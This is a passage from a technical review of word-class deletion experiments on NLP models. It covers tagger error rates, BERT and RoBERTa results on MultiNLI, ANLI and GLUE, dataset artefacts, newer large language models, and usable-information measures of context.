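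- It labels 0.96 × 250 = 240 nouns correctly, so 10 nouns stay in the text.
- It labels 240 ÷ 0.96 = 250 words as nouns, so it also deletes 10 words that aren't nouns.

The researcher would delete exactly 250 words, the correct number, so counting the deletions wouldn't reveal a problem. The tagger also looks very accurate, at 98%, because it misjudges whether a word is a noun only 20 times in 1,000.

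The 10 leftover nouns make up 1.3% of the remaining text. But if each is in a different sentence, 10 of the 50 sentences (20%) still contain a noun. If the mistakes are random, the expected share of sentences with a noun is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. An inference item made of two such sentences has ten nouns, so the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third.

The same mistakes make up a larger share of the text in a keep-only condition. Keeping only the words labelled as nouns would leave 240 nouns and 10 other words, so 4% of the remaining words would not be nouns. One verb among a handful of nouns could give a model a good deal of information about what happened.

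Tagging errors in a large class can also be comparable in number to all the words in a small class. If 4% of the 81,882 words tagged as nouns in the MultiNLI experiment were not nouns, deleting nouns also removed about 3,300 other words, more than three-quarters as many as the 4,233 deleted in the numeral condition.

### How errors distort the results

Words that the tagger misses stay in the text and make their class look less important than it is. Suppose a model scores 90% on intact text and would score 60% if every noun were deleted. If tagging errors leave a noun in a fifth of the sentences, and one noun is enough to restore the model's usual performance on those sentences, it will score 66%. Deleting nouns then appears to lower the score by 24 points instead of 30. One leftover noun would often restore less than that, so this is close to a worst case.

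Wrongly deleting other words makes nouns look more important than they are. Suppose the tagger catches every noun, but in a fifth of the sentences it also removes an important verb, and the model scores only 40% on those. Its overall score will be 56%, and deleting nouns will appear to lower the score by 34 points instead of 30. When a tagger both misses nouns and deletes other words, the errors can partly cancel out. But there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, even if the numbers of words are equal, because leaving in a name and deleting a "not" don't have equal and opposite effects.

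Tagging errors make comparisons between types of text especially risky. If a tagger finds 98% of the nouns in news articles and 90% in chat messages, and each sentence has five nouns, about 10% of the news sentences and 41% of the chat sentences would keep at least one noun. Under the same assumptions as before, the measured drop from deleting nouns would be about 27 points on news and 18 on chat. A researcher might conclude that the model relied more on nouns in news, even though it relied on them equally in both.

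Tagging errors can also be more common under some labels than others. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" is a strong cue for contradiction. If a tagger sometimes tagged "sleeping" as an adjective or a noun, deleting the verbs would leave that cue in place, mostly in sentence pairs labelled as contradictions. The model could then score well on those pairs, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that verbs were irrelevant to contradictions. A model trained on text with its verbs deleted could also learn to rely on the leftover words.

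A larger dataset reduces random variation, but a tagger that regularly mislabels *-ing* words will keep mislabeling them. Comparing two models on the same cut text is safer because both get the same words left in by mistake, though one model may make better use of them.

### Reducing the damage

The most direct way to avoid a tagger's errors is to use text that people have already tagged by hand, but most hand-tagged collections don't have labels for sentiment or inference. Unless someone adds them, researchers can only make simpler measurements, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A language model may also have seen a well-known collection in training.

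Hand tagging has errors as well. Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, proposed searching a collection for identical strings of words with different tags. A word seldom changes class when the words around it stay the same, so a difference suggests an annotator made a mistake. They demonstrated the method on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. The method can't find a mistake that annotators made every time.

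Language models can help find doubtful labels too. When Tichý and colleagues asked models to sort 318 clauses built around *-ing* words into three grammatical types, the best run disagreed with the human labels on only six. The researchers also found two clear mistakes and 15 debatable cases in the human labels.

It takes less work to keep the automatic tags, check a sample by hand and calculate a separate error rate for each class. Separate rates are useful because the tagger may be less accurate on some classes than others. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how language models handle German words for "the", used spaCy to label the grammatical gender and case of each article, then checked 20 examples from each of 12 groups. Overall, 83% of the labels were right, but accuracy was only 70% in the genitive groups, which cover uses such as possession. The study reached the same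 conclusions when it used only the groups with more accurate labels.

Twenty examples per group is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it well. If measured accuracy is 70% on 20 examples, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. To estimate a 4% error rate to within two percentage points, a researcher would need to check roughly 370 words per class, or almost 3,000 for eight classes.

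The sample also has to include words that remain in the text, because checking only the deleted words measures precision but not how many words the deletion missed. Missed words are harder to measure because they are rare. In the 1,000-word example, where 10 nouns remain among 750 words, a random check of 370 remaining words would find about five. Searching for likely errors is more efficient, such as looking for *-ing* words in a text whose adjectives were deleted.

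Researchers can correct the mistakes that a tagger keeps making. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) audited Stanza's output and found nine recurrent types of error, some involving participles (verb forms such as "brooding" or "broken"). It fixed the major systematic errors and excluded doubtful cases from the analysis. But the sentences that confuse a tagger are unlikely to be typical, so excluding them may leave mostly short, simple sentences, on which a model might behave differently.

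A fixed list, like the 116 function words that Yang and colleagues print, is easy to check for mistakes, but no list could cover all nouns or verbs. A list also can't distinguish between uses of the same word, such as "have" in the earlier example. If "like" is on the list as a preposition, the program will also delete the verb from "I don't really like skype", one of the sentences that Tichý and colleagues used. Their best models distinguished the uses of "like" about 95% of the time.

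A researcher can also run two taggers. Deleting only the words that both label as nouns removes fewer other words but leaves more nouns in place. Deleting every word that either tagger labels as a noun does the opposite. Testing the model on both versions shows how much the result depends on the disputed words. The two versions don't give strict limits, however, because both taggers can mislabel the same word. Many English taggers were trained on the same collection, and Wahde and colleagues found that the neural tagger often failed in the same circumstances as the older ones.

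A large language model is useful as a second tagger because it would probably make somewhat different mistakes, but it can be expensive. Tichý and colleagues sent a separate request for each word or phrase, with full instructions and the surrounding text. Across all their tasks, they used 4.18 billion tokens to get about 407,000 labels, or roughly 10,000 tokens per label. At that rate, tagging the roughly 323,000 words in the MultiNLI test set would take more than 3 billion tokens.

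Asking a model to tag a whole sentence at once costs much less, but the model may leave some words out. The fine-tuned models that Matsuda and colleagues tested on web text returned between 99.5% and 100% of the words. Answers can also change between runs. On the "like" task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical answers each time at the lowest randomness settings, but DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't. Researchers using such a model should save its tags and use the saved copy for every deletion.

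The most convincing check is to repeat the whole analysis with a different tagger. This takes fairly little compute if the researcher deletes words only from the test data, because the same trained model can be reused, but much more if every condition requires a newly trained model. Talman and colleagues had 192 combinations of task, word class and training method, and a second tagger would have doubled that. They could have avoided most of the extra training by repeating only the comparisons that mattered most to their conclusions, starting with those where a difference of a point or two decided which word class seemed more important.

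## How far do benchmark scores fall when a word class is removed?

BERT correctly labelled 83.74% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs when the text was intact and 69.80% when every noun was removed. Talman and colleagues published these figures in 2021, along with scores for seven other word classes. BERT dates from 2018 and its successor RoBERTa from 2019, so the results are now historical. But researchers still disagree about what such scores mean, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, have since repeated the deletions on current large language models.

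### Three ways to cut MultiNLI

In the 2021 study, Talman and colleagues deleted a class from the training pairs only, from the test pairs only (test-time deletion) or from both (matched training). The middle three columns of this table give BERT's accuracy in per cent:

| Class deleted | Training only | Test only | Both | Test words deleted | Points lost at test per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
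| Nouns | 80.72 | 69.80 | 73.38 | 81,882 | 0.17 |
| Adverbs | 80.21 | 72.41 | 75.69 | 17,639 | 0.64 |
| Verbs | 81.40 | 73.96 | 76.30 | 57,914 | 0.17 |
| Adjectives | 81.67 | 74.61 | 76.44 | 23,724 | 0.38 |
| Determiners | 83.15 | 79.29 | 81.32 | 32,921 | 0.13 |
| Numerals | 82.37 | 81.71 | 81.87 | 4,233 | 0.48 |
| Pronouns | 83.27 | 81.98 | 82.65 | 20,526 | 0.09 |
| Conjunctions | 83.09 | 82.75 | 83.10 | 9,458 | 0.10 |

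When only the training pairs lack nouns, BERT is tested on intact pairs. The 80.72% score therefore measures how well BERT learns the task from examples without nouns. Most of the missing nouns had already appeared in the ordinary text used for its original training. Deleting nouns at test time lowers the score much more. Removing them from the training pairs as well recovers part of the loss, perhaps because the model gets used to broken sentences.

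Differences of half a point mean little. The test set has about 9,800 pairs, and a different sample of that size could move a score by about 0.7 points either way. Talman and colleagues also report only one score per condition.

Other conditions kept only certain word classes in the test pairs and deleted the rest. Accuracy fell to 52.90% with only nouns and verbs left, and was 71.81% with all four content classes left. The second figure is slightly higher than the accuracy after deleting only nouns, even though keeping just the content classes removes 44% of the text and deleting nouns removes 25%.

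One number in the keep-only results looks wrong. For the version that keeps nouns, adverbs and verbs, the published table lists 67.58% for both cut training text and matched training. In the other four keep-only conditions, the score for cut training text is 3 to 11 points higher than the score for matched training, so someone may have copied a figure into the wrong column.

Training on cut text can be harmless. Talman and colleagues trained one model on the original pairs plus all eight cut versions, and it scored 84.09% on intact text, 0.35 points more than the ordinary model. They suggest that the cuts acted as regularisation, discouraging the model from relying too heavily on particular details. However, the gain is within the margin of error, and the training set was also nine times as large.

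### Points per deleted word

Deleting nouns lowered the score most, but there are also far more of them. Dividing the loss by the number of deleted words changes the order. Deleting 17,639 adverbs lowered the score by 11.33 points, or 0.64 per 1,000 words, nearly four times the rate for nouns. Numerals come second, at 0.48, although deleting them lowered the score by only two points in total.

Talman and colleagues point out that the training data has about 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs, yet deleting the adverbs from it lowered scores more than deleting the nouns did. They also compare 492,895 deleted adverbs with 886,966 deleted determiners. Those counts cover only the premises, but the full totals, 730,145 and 1,370,204, have almost the same ratio.

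The rate per word assumes that each deleted word does equal harm, which is unlikely, since the eighth noun missing from a pair probably matters less than the first. *SPAFIT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, puts the test set at 9,820 pairs, which works out to an average of 8.3 nouns and 1.8 adverbs per pair. The rate could therefore understate the harm from deleting a noun relative to an adverb. A fairer test would delete 17,639 nouns at random, to match the number of adverbs, and compare the damage with that from deleting all the adverbs.

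Comparing classes of similar size avoids most of this problem, and it shows that BERT got more out of MultiNLI's adverbs than its pronouns. The test set has slightly more pronouns than adverbs, but deleting the pronouns lowered accuracy by less than two points. In the keep-only conditions, adding adverbs to nouns and verbs raised accuracy by 9.7 points and adding adjectives raised it by 9.0, while adding pronouns raised it by only 1.7.

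### ANLI and the chance level

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is a harder inference dataset. Its annotators saw a premise and a target label, then tried to write a hypothesis that a strong model would get wrong, so they had reason to avoid cues that made the label easy to guess. The model was BERT in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two. Talman and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a bigger model than the version of BERT they used, on test pairs with words deleted.

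| Test set | Intact | Without nouns | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost | Nouns deleted per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.74% | 69.80% | 13.94 | 28% | 8.3 |
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8% | 43.7% | 30.1 | 74% | 28.2 |
| ANLI round 2 | 48.9% | 36.0% | 12.9 | 83% | 27.9 |
| ANLI round 3 | 44.4% | 32.4% | 12.0 | All of it | 22.6 |

Guessing among three labels scores 33.3%, so a model that loses all useful information should fall to about 33%, not to zero. The fifth column allows for this:

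share lost = (intact − cut) ÷ (intact − chance)

Removing nouns eliminates 13.94 of the 50.41 points above chance on MultiNLI, or 28%, and 30.1 of the 40.5 points on the first round of ANLI, or 74%. The later ANLI rounds show why the loss needs to be measured against the margin above chance. Their scores fell by slightly fewer points than MultiNLI's, but RoBERTa started only 16 and 11 points above chance, and without nouns it did little better than guessing or slightly worse.

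Talman and colleagues took ANLI's larger drop as evidence that it is the better dataset, with fewer artefacts for a model to rely on. But deleting nouns also removes more from ANLI. Its premises are long, and those in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, which is full of names. A first-round pair loses more than three times as many nouns as a MultiNLI pair. Nouns also make up 52% of the words in the eight deleted classes, compared with 33% in MultiNLI.

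Verbs give a fairer comparison because the two datasets have similar numbers of them, with 7.7 per pair in the first round of ANLI and 5.9 in MultiNLI. Deleting them removed 47% of the above-chance score on ANLI and 19% on MultiNLI. A difference of less than two verbs per pair seems too small to explain that gap. The difference between the two models doesn't explain it either. When Talman and colleagues tested a smaller RoBERTa on MultiNLI in 2022, it lost 28% of its above-chance score without nouns and 19% without verbs, the same as BERT.

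Removing words from only the training text also lowered scores more on ANLI than on MultiNLI. After training on text without nouns, RoBERTa scored 57.6% on intact first-round ANLI pairs, a loss of 16 points, while BERT lost three points on MultiNLI. The ANLI test pairs kept all their nouns, so the number of nouns in them can't directly explain the larger drop, but the long ANLI passages in the training data did lose many nouns.

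Some ANLI scores rose after a deletion. When conjunctions were removed, third-round accuracy went from 44.4% to 46.5%. Talman and colleagues suggest that removing minor words from a long premise makes the essential information easier to find. However, the 44.4% for intact text came from an earlier publication, and the publicly released model scored 45.5% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on the intact pairs. That leaves a gain of one point on 1,200 pairs, which could easily be luck.

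### Adverbs or negation?

Deleting adverbs cut the above-chance score by 22% on MultiNLI and by 17% on the first round of ANLI. None of the other seven word classes caused a larger proportional drop on MultiNLI than on that round of ANLI. One possible reason for the difference is that NLTK tags "not" as an adverb.

The Penn tag for adverbs covers "not", "n't" and "never", and NLTK maps that tag to the adverb class in its 12-class tagset. Deleting adverbs should therefore remove all three words but leave "no" before a noun (a determiner) and "nothing" (usually tagged as a noun). Talman and colleagues show no example pairs with adverbs removed, so this conclusion is based on the tagset rather than their edited data.

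Deleting adverbs removes "not", which could lower the score in two ways. First, it can change the correct answer. If the premise is "The shop is closed" and the hypothesis is "The shop is not open", the label is entailment. Without "not", the hypothesis contradicts the premise, but the researchers keep the old label, so a model that reads the new pair correctly is marked wrong. Second, the deletion removes an artefact that hints at the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that MultiNLI's annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so "not" in a hypothesis suggests contradiction whatever the premise contains.

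It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not established, that part of the adverb effect comes from deleting negation. To test this, a researcher could delete only "not", "n't" and "never" in one condition and all other adverbs in another. If the first deletion caused most of the 11.33-point drop, negation would be the main cause. The losses on each label would then help to show whether the model relied on the hint or used the meaning of "not". In the first case, it should lose accuracy mainly on contradictions with a negated hypothesis, and in the second, on negated pairs with any label.

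Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave four open-weight language models only the nouns and verbs of each premise-hypothesis pair, then put the adverbs back. On MultiNLI, the share of above-chance performance that the models kept rose by 19 to 24 percentage points. On ANLI, averaged over its three rounds, it rose by only 1 to 5 points, even though ANLI pairs have nearly as many adverbs (an average of 1.7, compared with 1.8). Putting adjectives back helped on both datasets. Adverbs therefore seem to be much more useful on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Negation is the obvious candidate explanation, but the test can't isolate its effect because it deletes all adverbs together.

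### Eight GLUE tasks

In 2022, Talman and colleagues extended the experiment to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English tests that includes MultiNLI. They fine-tuned the base-sized RoBERTa for each combination of task, word class and arrangement. These are the results for nouns, with verbs for comparison:

| Task | What the model has to judge | Intact | No nouns at test | No nouns in training or test | No verbs at test |
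|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 94.61 | 87.27 | 88.76 | 89.33 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 88.73 | 82.35 | 80.15 | 85.54 |
| MultiNLI | How a premise and hypothesis relate | 87.89 | 72.85 | 77.46 | 77.61 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 70.04 | 53.79 | 47.29 | 65.70 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 91.32 | 72.57 | 84.17 | 86.01 |
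| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.64 | 71.02 | 82.02 | 87.41 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 90.08 | 56.12 | 63.52 | 85.54 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.05 | 17.75 | 34.33 | 4.30 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100. Talman and colleagues concluded that a model doesn't need to understand what sentences mean to do well on most GLUE tasks.

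The raw scores make some tasks look more robust than they are. About two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" scores in the high sixties. Deleting nouns lowered RoBERTa's raw score by 7%, but it removed nearly a third of the model's score above that baseline. On QNLI, where guessing scores 50%, the same deletion removed about half of the above-chance score. SST-2 lost the least, about 16% of its above-chance score.

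The large drop in the CoLA score is hard to interpret because deleting words can change the correct label. A grammatical sentence usually becomes ungrammatical without its verbs, but the researchers kept the original labels. Even a model that judged grammar perfectly would call almost every shortened sentence ungrammatical, so its correlation with those labels would be close to zero, in line with the reported score of 4.30.

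### A training run that failed

A model trained on text without nouns scores 47.29% on RTE, or 131 of 277 test pairs, whether or not the test text has nouns. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) reports that always giving the more common of RTE's two labels scores 53%, so always giving the other would score about 47%. The model had apparently learned to give every pair the less common label regardless of the text, so removing nouns from the test text would not change its score.

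Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on RTE was prone to failures of this kind. They count a run as failed if the model ends up doing no better than it would by always choosing the most common label. In their failed runs, the training signal almost vanished before it reached the model's lower layers, so most of the network hardly changed. These runs used larger models and intact text, so such failures can happen even when no nouns are removed.

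Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also noticed the match with 131 out of 277. They trained three new models on RTE with the nouns removed. These models averaged 62.9% on intact text and 56.7% on text without nouns. Their model trained on intact text scored 70.8%, so removing the nouns from the training data lowered the score by about 8 points, rather than the 23 in the original study.

The result for test-time deletion doesn't have this problem, because that model was trained normally. With nouns removed, it labeled 149 of 277 pairs correctly (53.79%). Always choosing the more common label would get 146 right.

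### Leftover words

Talman and colleagues interpreted the scores more cautiously in 2022 than in 2021. In 2021, they attributed the high scores to artefacts and other cues, although they allowed that BERT might also be filling gaps. In 2022, they pointed to remaining lexical cues and "possibly" artefacts. Lexical cues aren't necessarily artefacts. In a film review, for example, "awful" is a good reason to expect a negative verdict.

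Whether such a word counts as an artefact depends on the definition. *Competency Problems* (2021) starts from the strict assumption that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label. On that view, even "awful" is a spurious cue. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) calls a correlation an artefact only if it exists in the dataset but would not exist in an ideal sample of the task. By this definition, "awful" is not an artefact, because it would predict bad reviews in any fair sample, but "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction is one, because it reflects how annotators dealt with photo captions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) notes that researchers often use "spurious correlation" without a clear definition. The looser definition seems more useful here, since under the strict one a deletion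 test on film reviews would almost inevitably show that models rely on spurious cues.

Talman and colleagues examined what remained after the deletions in the two tasks whose scores fell least. In MRPC, 76% of the noun-less pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly still contained a word in one sentence and a listed paraphrase of it in the other, which is a legitimate reason to suspect that the sentences mean the same. But they give no figure for the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong, and it might be just as high, because MRPC's non-paraphrases also tend to share a lot of wording.

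On SST-2, RoBERTa classified 761 sentences correctly after their nouns were deleted. NRCLex, the word-list program mentioned earlier, found the right sentiment in 383 of those. With the adjectives deleted as well, RoBERTa still classified 672 sentences correctly, about 77% of the test set, but NRCLex found the right sentiment in only 125 of them.

The word list accounts for half of RoBERTa's successes in one condition and a fifth in the other. Some of the gap must come from the list's own errors, such as rating "an unclassifiably awful in - and" as positive. The tagger may also have left some opinion words in the text, as it did with "brooding". We can't tell from these counts whether any other clues RoBERTa used were legitimate.

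Neither study asked people to label the text after words were removed. BERT's 69.80% on noun-less MultiNLI pairs would be unremarkable if readers could label 65% of them correctly, but the case for artefacts would be much stronger if readers scored close to chance.

### Guessing the missing words

RoBERTa was trained to predict hidden words, so it might be able to restore some of what a researcher deletes. Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC by hiding the first noun of each sentence and having RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were deleted. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%.

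Talman and colleagues think that RoBERTa's ability to guess a missing noun could partly explain the high MRPC scores. The test may overstate this ability, because it marked where the noun had been, and the deletion conditions don't. It may also understate it, because only the exact word counted as correct. Guessing "company" where the text had "firm" was marked wrong, even though it recovers nearly all the information needed.

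The results for different word classes do not fit the guessing explanation especially well. RoBERTa restored verbs about twice as often as nouns, which agrees with the smaller losses from deleting verbs. But there are also fewer verbs than nouns, and two sentences about the same event may share names and numbers even if their verbs differ. A better test of the guessing explanation would be to sort the pairs with deleted words by how well the model restores those words, then check whether it labels the easily restored pairs more accurately.

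### What newer models show

Several researchers have now run deletion tests on large language models. *CAVEWOMAN* tests them on questions with word classes removed, and *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tests them on prompts with function words and punctuation removed. The 2026 experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are closest to the original ones because they used the same datasets, tagset and deletions.

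Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first retrained BERT and RoBERTa, and all eight of their MultiNLI scores were within 0.6 points of the published ones. They then tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by prompting them for a one-word answer. Removing words pushed many of these models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs without nouns. To correct for this, the researchers usually subtracted each label's average score before choosing the highest, where a model's answer probabilities were available. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance performance without nouns, up from 22%.

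The gap between the two datasets was much the same as before. When nouns were removed, the seven of the eight models that answered without first writing out any reasoning kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI, and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%.

A large model might have seen the test pairs during training and recognised them even after words were deleted. OLMo's training data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of that data for the premises. They made 80 comparisons between pairs whose premise they found and pairs whose premise they didn't. Only seven showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions.

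They also created new pairs that none of the models could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and the other avoiding its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs in the MultiNLI style and 148 cue-free pairs remained.

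When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37–57%). The number of nouns in the premises, which was the main weakness in comparing MultiNLI with ANLI, is unlikely to explain this difference because both styles used the same pool of premises. There is also no obvious reason why missing nouns would be easier to guess in one style than in the other. This is the best evidence so far that artefacts help models cope with missing nouns.

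Artefacts don't explain everything, since the models still kept 37–57% on pairs designed to lack the usual cues. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 41.9% of these pairs correctly, somewhat better than guessing, so some weaker cues may have survived. The samples are also small, a single volunteer labelled most of the pairs, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Even so, much of the remaining performance probably comes from useful words, correct guesses or both.

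On MultiNLI, the models did much better when they saw both the premise and the hypothesis without nouns than when they saw the whole hypothesis and no premise. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance without nouns and 26% without the premise. For the larger OLMo model, the figures were 70% and 39%. The words left in the premise therefore helped considerably, and cues in the hypothesis alone can't explain the scores without nouns.

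That doesn't prove that the models used the premise as a careful reader would. They may have treated words that appear in both sentences as a sign of entailment. In 2021, Talman and colleagues tested this by comparing BERT's accuracy on each test set with words removed to the amount of wording its sentence pairs shared. They found no clear relationship, but they compared averages for whole test sets, which show little about why BERT gave the answer it did for any one pair.

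Background knowledge can also keep scores high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. They measured how reliably each model ranked the "yes" questions above the "no" questions. The models kept 88–98% of their above-chance performance when nouns were deleted from the passages, and 64–89% when the passages were removed entirely. They could answer many of the questions from background knowledge. On recent test sets, a classifier given only the questions did no better than always answering "yes". Scores can therefore stay high after deletion even when a dataset's questions contain no obvious artefacts.

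The ranking of word classes also depends on whether words are deleted or replaced. *MERGE* (2025) replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives in SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. For the strongest model in its comparison, replacing verbs hurt performance more overall than replacing nouns, whereas deleting verbs from MultiNLI had lowered BERT's score less than deleting nouns.

Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, was the only exception to the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, it kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. It might infer the missing words as it reasons, which would help most on long ANLI passages with plenty of context. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 pairs from each dataset or ANLI round, couldn't correct for a preference for one answer, and tested no other reasoning model.

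## Does a lower score show lost information or only unfamiliar input?

A model trained on complete sentences may fail on "The ran from the" because it needed the nouns. It may also fail because its training included nothing similar, even if the remaining words contain everything it needs. Deleting words only at test time doesn't separate these two causes. BERT lost 14 points on MultiNLI pairs without nouns, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the information in the nouns.

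### Deleting words from an LSTM's context

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test on next-word prediction in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They used an LSTM, a neural network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running record forward. They trained it on ordinary text and gave it 300 tokens of context. Then they deleted either all the content words or all the function words more than 5, 20 or 100 tokens before the word to be predicted.

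They measured the damage in perplexity. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

The LSTM's perplexity on intact newspaper text was 59, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 59 equally likely words.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that deleting the content words from 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by only 17%. Deleting the function words raised it by about 15%, much the same as deleting an equal number of random words.

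The random deletions control for the number of words removed, but only partly for how unfamiliar the remaining text is. A newspaper article with half its words deleted at random still contains recognisable fragments. Without its content words, it becomes a long run of words like "of the to a in the", which would never have appeared in the LSTM's training data. This unfamiliarity could explain some of the gap between 65% and 17%.

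The small losses are easier to interpret than the large ones. When the deletions began 20 tokens back, removing function words made little difference. The cut text was just as odd as before, so the LSTM apparently neither relied on those words at that distance nor was disrupted by their absence.

Khandelwal and colleagues deliberately kept the mismatch between training and test input to learn what an ordinarily trained LSTM uses. They call their losses upper bounds, which would probably shrink if the model had also trained on altered text. Limiting their LSTM to the last 13 tokens at test time raised perplexity by 25%. For comparison, they cite Chelba and colleagues (2017), who trained an LSTM with only 13 tokens of context and found a rise of about 8%. The gap suggests how much the losses might shrink, but the two training methods differed in other ways too, so unfamiliar input may not explain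 all of it.

### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas dealt with this problem by training a new model on each version of the text. A model trained on 100 million words of text cut down to its nouns has had plenty of practice with such input. If it still predicts worse than a model trained on the full text, unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the reason.

Their measure is usable information, which they take from Xu and colleagues (2020). For a context X and a next word Y:

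usable information = lowest loss when predicting Y without X − lowest loss when predicting Y with X

"Lowest" means the best result that any model of a chosen type can achieve. The restriction to one type matters because a text can contain information that no model of that type can use. For example, suppose a text contains a hash of a password, which is the password scrambled by a one-way formula. In principle the hash identifies the password almost completely, but no practical program can reverse the formula, so the hash contains no usable information about the password.

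To find out how much a particular cut removes, O'Connor and Andreas compare three losses:

ablated information = (L_cut − L_full) ÷ (L_none − L_full)

- **L_full** is the loss of a model that trains and is tested with the complete distant context.
- **L_none** is the loss of a model that gets no distant context.
- **L_cut** is the loss of a model that trains and is tested with the distant context after the cut.

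All three models also see the same intact text just before the word they predict. The denominator measures how much the distant context improves prediction, and the numerator measures how much of that improvement deleting the words removes.

Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the full context, 3.10 with no distant context and 3.02 with only the nouns of the distant context. The three models' perplexities are then 20.1, 22.2 and 20.5. The full distant context lowers the loss by 0.10, and cutting it down to nouns raises the loss by 0.02, so the ablated information is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%. A result of 0% would mean that the cut removed nothing useful, and 100% would mean that the model did no better than with no distant context.

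O'Connor and Andreas used the GPT-2 architecture and trained every model from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model got 512 tokens of distant context, a separator and then up to 512 tokens of intact text. They deleted words only from the distant context. Their "mid-range" results cover the first 256 tokens after the separator, and their "long-range" results the next 256. Most predictions therefore had a good deal of intact text before them, so the experiment provides little evidence about grammar within a sentence.

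### What the retrained models lost

One example sentence is "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group." Keeping only the nouns leaves "Mr. Vinken chairman Elsevier N.V. publishing group". Across the whole test set, keeping only nouns removed 20% of the usable information in the mid-range condition, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words removed considerably more.

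In the long-range condition, models that got only the content words predicted better than models that got the full text. By definition, usable information can't be negative, because an ideal model could ignore any words that didn't help. Real models can't always do this. O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the full text gave their models more chances to overfit, which means learning accidental details of the training articles that don't carry over to new ones. Perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on the training text.

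They also tried filling the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from even earlier in the article. This raised usable information by 0.2% in the mid-range condition and lowered it by 0.6% in the long-range one. These results fit the overfitting explanation, but the changes are too small to rule out others. If the explanation is right, less overfitting may also have made the mid-range losses look smaller than they were. The nouns-only cut may then have removed more than 20% of what a better-trained model could use. A model trained on far more text would probably overfit less and might gain nothing from the deletions.

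The other conditions tested what else the distant context might be providing:

| Change to the distant context | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle the groups of three across the whole context | 31% | 50% |
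| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace it with the 512 tokens that came before it | 55% | 69% |

The last row tests whether distant context provides only the topic. An earlier passage of the same article usually has the same topic, but it was a poor substitute for the original context. Keeping only names, such as "Vinken Elsevier N.V. Dutch", removed about a third of the information, so names aren't the whole explanation either.

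Fully shuffling the context removed 84% of the long-range information, even though every noun was still there, while deleting everything except content words removed none. This may be because deletion keeps the remaining words in order, so "Elsevier" is still next to "N.V.". Moving whole sentences caused smaller losses, which also suggests that words are most useful beside their original neighbours.

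A comparison of common and rare words is harder to interpret. O'Connor and Andreas kept either the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, which makes up 80% of the text, or the rarest 98%, which makes up the other 20%. The frequent words were more useful, but keeping them left four times as much text. The paper's example of the frequent-word condition also lacks "is", "of" and "the", which should be among the most frequent words, so the rule used may have differed from the one described.

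The paper's abstract also doesn't match its results. It states that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each remove less than 15% of the usable information in both ranges. But the body reports 20% for keeping only nouns in the mid-range condition and 55% for shuffling all the words within each sentence in the long-range condition. The figures in the body are safer to cite.

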